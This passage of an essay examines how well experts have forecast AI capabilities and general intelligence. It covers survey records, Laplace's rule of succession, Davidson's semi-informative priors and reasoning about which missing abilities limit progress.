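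Someone who thinks the models lack understanding could say that they do not really know what a chart or an experiment is for. That fits the blunder with the empty answers very well, but it fits the jump from 65% to 82% less well, unless Anthropic found part of what was missing within a few weeks. If the problem is instead a lack of feedback, judgment should improve one kind of work at a time, starting where experts' verdicts are cheapest to collect. If the models lack understanding, judgment should improve in nearly every kind of work at once, including those for which no company has paid for verdicts.

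## What does a stall say about when general intelligence will arrive?

Researchers have been predicting when general intelligence will arrive almost since the field began. They have also predicted when AI would gain many of the separate abilities that general intelligence would need, and enough of those dates have now passed to show how well experts forecast the arrival of abilities AI still lacks.

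### Dates that came too early

Two early forecasts of general machine intelligence were far off. In 1965 Herbert Simon wrote that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a man can do. Around 1970, Life magazine quoted Marvin Minsky as expecting a machine with the general intelligence of an average person in three to eight years, though Minsky later said the magazine had misquoted him.

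Moravec based his dates for machine intelligence on hardware. In *Mind Children* he put the brain's speed at about 10 trillion calculations a second and expected a $10 million computer to match it by 2010. Virginia Tech built one for about $5 million in 2003, seven years early, and it was no more intelligent than other computers of its day. By then Moravec had raised his estimate of the brain's speed tenfold. Even a good hardware forecast isn't enough to predict when intelligence will arrive unless someone also knows what program to run.

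Even cautious forecasts can be too optimistic. The computer designer Gordon Bell left speech research in 1960 because he thought useful progress would take 20 years. In *The Revolution Yet to Happen*, an essay he co-wrote in 1997, he admits that this was too optimistic by almost a factor of two. The same essay assumes that by 2010 every electronic device, including toys and watches, would have speech input and output, but that year Fortner declared speech recognition dead.

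### Dates that came too late

In 1997, 2003 and 2009, Roger Moore asked researchers at a speech recognition workshop to predict when each of a list of possible events would happen (Moore, 2011, *Progress and prospects for speech technology*). For the twelve events included in both of the first two surveys, the predicted dates moved back by an average of six years between 1997 and 2003, so on average the researchers felt no closer to them. By 2009, their overall view was that classic applications such as dictating text might never happen. Two years later, Microsoft published its deep network for phone calls.

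The most useful survey for checking forecasts was conducted in May and June 2016. For *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), Grace, Salvatier and colleagues asked researchers who had published at two leading machine learning conferences when AI would reach 32 milestones, and 352 replied. The table gives the date by which AI had a 50% chance of reaching each milestone listed, according to their combined forecast.

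| Milestone, as the researchers read it | Even chance by | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Win the World Series of Poker | Early 2020 | A program beat top professionals in 2019, though not at that event |
| Fold laundry as well and as fast as a typical clothing-shop worker | Early 2022 | Not yet; robots fold neatly but slowly |
| Transcribe varied accents in noise as well as a typical person | Spring 2024 | Roughly on time |
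| Write a history essay that gets high grades at school | Early 2026 | About three years early |
| Match the best entrants in the Putnam, a mathematics contest for undergraduates | 2050 | Passed by 2026 |
| Routinely prove theorems fit for top journals, and choose which theorems to prove | About 2060 | The proofs came by 2026; choosing the theorems is less settled |

The same group of people, in the same weeks, predicted laundry at least four years too early and the Putnam about 24 years too late. They expected laundry to come decades before the Putnam, but the Putnam came first. Someone applying Moravec's paradox would have put mathematics first. The samples were small, though, with 30 answers on laundry and 45 on the Putnam.

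Later surveys repeated the mistake about mathematics. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reported that researchers surveyed in autumn 2023 expected AI to take 27 years, until 2050, to solve a long-standing open problem such as one of the Millennium Prize problems. When researchers were surveyed again in December 2024, their forecast was about 2054. AI solved a Millennium problem in September 2026. When the 2023 survey asked for an occupation likely to be among the last that machines could take over, the most common category of answer was computer and mathematical work.

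Forecasts for all tasks together are harder to grade, because nobody can yet say when the event will happen. They depend heavily on how the question is put:

- In 2023 researchers gave an even chance that machines would do every *task* better and more cheaply than people by 2047. For every *occupation*, which sounds like nearly the same thing, the date was 2116.
- Researchers who named a year for a 50% chance put it 17 years away. Those who instead gave probabilities for fixed years put it 34 years away.
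- In 2016, researchers who had been undergraduates in Asia expected it in 30 years, and those from North America in 74.

The forecast date for AI being able to do every task barely moved between the 2016 and 2022 surveys, from 2061 to 2060, but moved 13 years closer, to 2047, in the 2023 survey. Forecasts for the 32 individual tasks moved only one year closer on average between 2022 and 2023, so changed views about the separate abilities can't explain the jump. ChatGPT came out between those two surveys, and it may have changed people's general impression of AI more than their view of any one task.

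### The forecasts of 2025 and 2026

Todd (2026) scored 18 months of more recent forecasts, including his own, in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*. The general public and superforecasters, who have the best records at predicting world events, underestimated AI progress the most. AI experts did better but also underestimated it. Only the heads of AI companies tended to be too optimistic. What they promised in six months usually took six to 18 months.

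| Forecast | Expected | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Todd: score on the mathematics benchmark FrontierMath, end of 2026 | 32% | 94% by September |
| Todd: score on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test, end of 2026 | 23% | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Superforecasters: combined yearly revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic, end of 2026 | $90 billion | $100 billion by July |
| Most forecasters: length of task that AI completes 80% of the time, end of 2026 | 3 hours | Passed in April |

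The last of these shows how quickly a forecast can go out of date. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* describes a survey that opened on April 20, 2026, when the figure was 1.5 hours. The median forecasts of experts, superforecasters and the public for the end of the year were all between three and four hours. By Todd's count, a model had already reached three hours that month.

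Todd attributes his errors to two causes. He had placed many forecasts halfway between the slow trend before 2024 and the faster trend after it, and the faster trend continued. He also had not realized that a rise from 2% to 4% on a benchmark is about as much progress as a rise from 10% to 20%.

Some forecasts from these years were too fast. *AI 2027*, a scenario published in 2025, described AI systems taking over programming and then reaching superintelligence during 2027. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026), Lifland and Kokotajlo, who co-wrote the scenario, found that progress was running at about 65% of the pace it described, an estimate they later revised to 75%. At 65%, a year's worth of predicted progress takes about 18 months, a much smaller error than being 28 years off on a Millennium problem.

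In a 2025 Epoch AI podcast, Ege Erdil said he had cut his estimate of the time until AI can do any remote job from 40 years to 30, after AI's mathematical ability and revenue both grew faster than he had predicted. His colleague Matthew Barnett asked why he didn't cut it further, since a forecaster who is always surprised in the same direction can predict the next revision and should make it now. Erdil answered that he had revised his view too few times to conclude that he was biased.

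People who extended measured trends have the best record of long-range forecasting. According to *Forecasting alpha is running out* (Nardo, 2026), the technical predictions in the 2021 essay *What 2026 Looks Like* mostly held up, while those about politics and culture mostly did not. The essay's method was to trust straight lines on logarithmic graphs even when they led to strange conclusions.

Experts' early forecasts of complete human-level AI were far too soon, and their recent forecasts about mathematics were far too late. But these cases aren't a representative sample, because people remember Simon's and Minsky's forecasts for being wrong, and Todd's 18 months fell in a period when progress had sped up. A forecaster can't correct expert opinion just by shifting it a fixed number of years.

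### Thirty failed years

If experts are unreliable, perhaps the length of the failure is informative. The French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace introduced a formula for this with the question of whether the sun will rise tomorrow.

We can treat each year as one try, with the same unknown chance of success. Before the first try, we assume that every chance from 0 to 100% is equally likely. After n failures and no successes, the chance of success on the next try is then 1/(n + 2). The 2 comes from the starting assumption, which works like having already seen one success and one failure.

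After 30 failed years, the chance of success in the next year is 1/32, or 3%. The chance of failing in each of the next ten years is 31/32 × 32/33 × … × 40/41, which simplifies to 31/41, so the chance of at least one success is 10/41, or 24%. In general, after n failed years, the chance of success within k years is k/(n + k + 1).

By the formula, after n years of failure there is an even chance of success within another n + 1. That means about 30 more years for a capability that has resisted for 30, and about six for one that has resisted for five. The expected date moves later as the failures continue, a little like the dates in Moore's surveys.

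By 2010 researchers had worked on recognising speech in phone calls for roughly 20 years, so the rule would have given a 7/28, or 25%, chance of success within seven years. Machines matched professional transcribers in 2017. The forecast was sensible, and much better than Fortner's, but a single success can't show whether 25% was the right number.

The rule uses only whether the machine has reached the goal, which leaves out most of what people mean by a stall. It gives the same result whether the error rate has halved every five years or has not changed in thirty. If anybody has measured the rate of progress, those measurements are better evidence than the number of years without success.

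### Davidson's repair

Tom Davidson, then at the foundation Open Philanthropy, applied this kind of reasoning to general intelligence. In *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, Davidson (2021) imagines someone who went into isolation in 1956, when AI research began, and has since heard only how much effort the field put in and that it had not succeeded. Davidson asks what that person should expect, and defines success as programs that do virtually any mental task as well as any human, for no more money.

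Laplace's rule gives a 16/81 chance, or about 20%, of success between 2020 and 2036. Davidson thinks this is much too high because the rule starts from too high an estimate. In 1956, it would have given researchers a 50% chance of success in their first year and a 91% chance in their first ten. The result also depends on an arbitrary choice of how long a try lasts. If a try lasts a month instead of a year, the chance for the first ten years becomes 99%.

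He fixes this by deliberately choosing the first year's chance of success, 1/N. After n failures, the chance for the next year becomes 1/(N + n), and the chance within k years becomes k/(N + n + k − 1). Laplace's rule is the case where N is 2. The formula shows how much 64 years of failure should change a person's estimate.

| Chance in the first year | Chance within 16 years, before any failure | Chance within 16 years, after 64 failures |
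|---|---|---|
| 1/2 (Laplace) | 94% | 20% |
| 1/100 | 14% | 8.9% |
| 1/300 | 5.1% | 4.2% |
| 1/1,000 | 1.6% | 1.5% |

A long stall should greatly change the forecast of someone who expected quick success, but barely change that of someone who expected centuries of work. Someone who gives general intelligence a 1% chance of arriving by 2036 can't justify that estimate by decades of failure alone. They must have thought the problem extremely hard to begin with. The same applies to single capabilities. Thirty years without success at folding laundry should change the forecast of someone who expected it in five years, as researchers did in 2016, much more than that of someone who expected it in a hundred.

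The result now depends on N. Davidson looked at how long other ambitious technical projects took, how often a technology transforms work, and how long mathematicians needed to settle famous conjectures. His list of 11 major scientific and technical advances has a median completion time of 75 years. He calls each of these three arguments fairly weak, and settled on 1/300, with a plausible range from 1/1,000 to 1/100.

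A second setting controls how quickly failures lower the starting estimate. In an example from Epoch AI's *Grokking “Semi-informative priors over AI timelines”* (2022), someone who starts with an estimate of 1/100 but is very unsure of it lowers it to 1/200 after a hundred failures, while someone much more confident in the same estimate lowers it only to 1/110.

A reader of the LessWrong copy of *Grokking “Semi-informative priors over AI timelines”* objected that there was never a clear "first trial" at building general intelligence, so its chance of success is meaningless. Davidson could answer that N is only a way to state how long one would have expected the project to take. That defence is fair, but he would be conceding that N comes mostly from judgment.

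### Counting computation instead of years

A year of research in the 1970s, when a laboratory shared one slow computer, was a much weaker attempt at general intelligence than a year in the 2020s. So Davidson also counts attempts by research effort and by computation. When counting by computation, Davidson assumes that each 1% increase in the most computation ever used to build one AI system has the same unknown chance of producing general intelligence.

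To compare this with calendar years, he needs an exchange rate. It can be worked out like this:

1. Research effort in the United States grew by about 4.3% a year from 1930 to 2014. At that pace the total doubles in about 16.5 years, so one doubling of research counts as 16.5 typical years.
2. Over seven years in which AI research roughly doubled, better methods cut the computation needed for one image recognition test 44-fold, or between five and six halvings. Davidson therefore counts one doubling of research as worth about five doublings of computation.
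3. Each doubling of computation then counts as about 3.3 typical years.

He starts with a dollar's worth of computing in 1956 and ends with GPT-3 in 2020, which cost about $4.6 million to train. Computing also became 100 billion times cheaper over that period, so the amount of computing used doubled nearly 59 times. For 2036 he assumes that computing will be another hundred times cheaper, and he uses either a cautious or a bold figure for spending.

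| How tries are counted | Tries from 1956 to 2020 | Tries from 2020 to 2036 | Chance by 2036 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calendar years | 64 | 16 | 4.2% |
| Computation, largest run costs $100 million | about 193 | about 37 | 7% |
| Computation, largest run costs $100 billion | about 193 | about 69 | 13% |

The count of past failures triples, which lowers the chance of success per try. But far more tries fit into the next 16 years, and this second effect is larger. When Davidson adds estimates based on the computing power of brains and evolution, his central figure for this method rises to 15%.

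Training compute has already grown faster than the cautious version assumes. Nardo lists as correct a prediction that the largest training run in 2024 would use about 5 × 10^25 operations. GPT-3 used 3 × 10^23 four years earlier, so compute doubled more than seven times in that period, which is two thirds of the doublings the cautious version allows for sixteen years. But each doubling without success counts as another failure, so faster growth doesn't raise the estimate without limit.

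In the 2023 survey, Grace and colleagues asked researchers how much slower AI would have progressed over the past decade if each of five inputs, taken separately, had been halved. The researchers thought that a smaller fall in the price of computing would have slowed progress most, and that less work by researchers would have been among the cuts that slowed it least. But the answers for the five inputs were fairly close together, which gives some support to Davidson's choice to weight calendar years, research effort and computation equally, rather than counting computation alone.

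The starting date matters for a similar reason. Moravec argued that AI researchers worked with about one MIPS for thirty years. If he was right that almost nothing could have succeeded on such machines, those years should barely count as tries. Starting the count in 2000 and using a first-year chance of 1/100 raises Davidson's calendar-year figure from 9% to 12%. If we instead count tries by research effort and assume faster growth in the field, the same changes raise the figure from 15% to 25%. A stall caused by weak hardware is therefore weak evidence about what happens once the hardware is strong.

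Davidson's overall estimate for 2036 was 8%, with a range from 1% to 18%, and he allowed a 10% chance that general intelligence is impossible. If it had not arrived by the end of 2025, the estimate would fall to 4.6%. Under his definition it had not, but 4.6% is not a good forecast in December 2026, because his imaginary hermit doesn't know that AI systems prove famous conjectures or meet most of an employer's requirements on office tasks. Davidson deliberately left out such evidence to find a starting estimate that he could then adjust using other evidence.

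### The weakest part

If general intelligence requires several abilities, it will arrive only when the last of them does. Suppose it requires five, and each has an even chance of reaching human level by 2035. If they are independent, the chance of having all five by then is one half to the fifth power, or about 3%. If a single advance would produce all five, the chance is 50%.

The truth is probably somewhere in between. Suppose progress is equally likely to be fast or slow. Each ability independently has an 80% chance of being achieved if progress is fast, and a 20% chance if it is slow. Each ability still has a 50% chance overall, but the chance of achieving all five is now about 16%.

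If general intelligence requires several abilities, the one furthest behind limits how soon it can arrive. If four abilities each have a 90% chance of arriving by a given date and a fifth has a 10% chance, the chance of having all five by then is at most 10%, however closely they are linked, and 6.6% if they are independent. The wait for all five is also longer than the average wait for each one. If each is equally likely to arrive at any time in the next 30 years, independently of the others, each takes 15 years on average, but the last to arrive takes an average of 25.

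Expert forecasts often give an earlier date for machines doing every task than for machines doing one of those tasks, which is inconsistent. In 2023, experts expected machines to do every task better than people by 2047, but not to solve a famous open problem in mathematics until 2050. In 2016, they expected machines to do every task within 45 years, but expected automating the job of AI researcher to take between 80 and 124 years, depending on where they had studied. Different people answered the different questions, and some may have taken a job to involve more than its tasks, so individual experts may not have been inconsistent.

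Davidson tried a version of his model in which general intelligence requires several independent parts. Surprisingly, with a first-year chance of 1/300, his estimate of the chance that it arrives by 2036 rises from 4.2% to 5.4% with two parts and to 6.9% with a hundred. He holds the chance of success in the first century fixed, and needing many parts makes success in the early decades very unlikely, so more of the chance falls in the later ones. The model also assumes only that at least one part is missing, so someone who knows that several hard ones are missing should lower the estimate.

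Broad models tend to gain many abilities together from the same training, which favours the higher end of the range from 3% to 50%. But GPT-5 scored no better than GPT-4 on some abilities, which is a reason to keep the estimate below 50%.

If general intelligence requires any four of the five independent abilities rather than all five, the chance of reaching it rises from 3% to 19%, and if any three are enough, it is 50%. Dropping the first requirement alone multiplies the chance by six, so the definition of general intelligence deserves as much attention as the technology. In 2012 and 2013, Müller and Bostrom (2016, *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*) asked experts about machines that could do *most* human professions as well as a typical person, and the usual answer was that the chance would reach 50% between 2040 and 2050. When Grace and colleagues asked in 2016 about *every*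 task, the corresponding date was 2061, and the change from "most" to "every" may explain part of the difference.

Which parts matter also depends on what the forecaster wants to know. Erdil argued in the podcast that mathematics is only one of perhaps hundreds of bottlenecks to technological progress, and that few people earn their living by it. He thought ordinary competence, such as adapting a plan when circumstances change, mattered much more. On that view, a system can become superhuman at mathematics without bringing large economic effects much closer.

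A system can sometimes use a strength to cover for a weakness. Deep Blue made up for a poor sense of position by calculating further ahead, and language models make up for a lack of lasting memory by reading notes. If a strength can always cover for one missing ability, a system that would otherwise need five abilities effectively needs only four.

Knowing how to do a task doesn't always make a model able to do it. Erdil's example was Claude playing the video game *Pokémon Red* in early 2025. The model had been trained on many guides and could have told a stuck player what to do, but it took about 72 hours to get out of one cave. Barnett had watched an AI agent get stuck on web pages, unable to find the button that led to the next one, even though a chatbot shown the same page could probably have explained it. This weakness did not last long, though, since by late 2026 the best models could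 win at *Slay the Spire*.

Substitution can also be expensive, as it was in GPT-6 Astra's run on the ARC-AGI-3 games. Under a definition like Davidson's, which requires a machine to cost no more than a person, substitution this expensive doesn't count until the price falls.

**Can AI close the remaining gaps itself?** If AI becomes good enough at AI research, it might find the missing methods soon after. The date of general intelligence would then depend mainly on when AI gets that good at research, and the odds in the example would move from 3% back toward 50%. *AI 2027* is based on this idea and puts about a year between the automation of programming and superintelligence. Lifland and Kokotajlo calculate that at 65% of the scenario's pace, this period would run from late 2027 to the middle of 2029. Leaving aside any help from AI, they expect it to take longer because computing power and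 the number of researchers will grow more slowly.

In a 2016 survey by Grace and colleagues, half of the researchers thought the argument for an intelligence explosion was unlikely to be correct, and 29% thought it was likely to be correct. Their record of forecasting AI progress in mathematics is a reason not to rely on these judgments.

There are two better reasons for caution. The first is that AI is supposed to close the remaining gaps by doing AI research, but this research requires judgment about what to try next, which models still lack. The second is that research involves waiting for experiments. If experiments that AI can't speed up take half of the time, and AI does the thinking in the other half ten times faster, research as a whole is only 1.8 times faster, and a gap that would have taken ten years to close takes five and a half.

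How much automated researchers could help depends on why an ability lags. If continual learning is held up by a missing idea, thousands of them working around the clock might find it quickly. A robot that needs years of varied practice with real objects would gain less, unless they found a way for it to learn from fewer hours of practice or in simulation. Judgment about projects that take months to succeed or fail would also improve slowly, because learning it requires waiting for the results.
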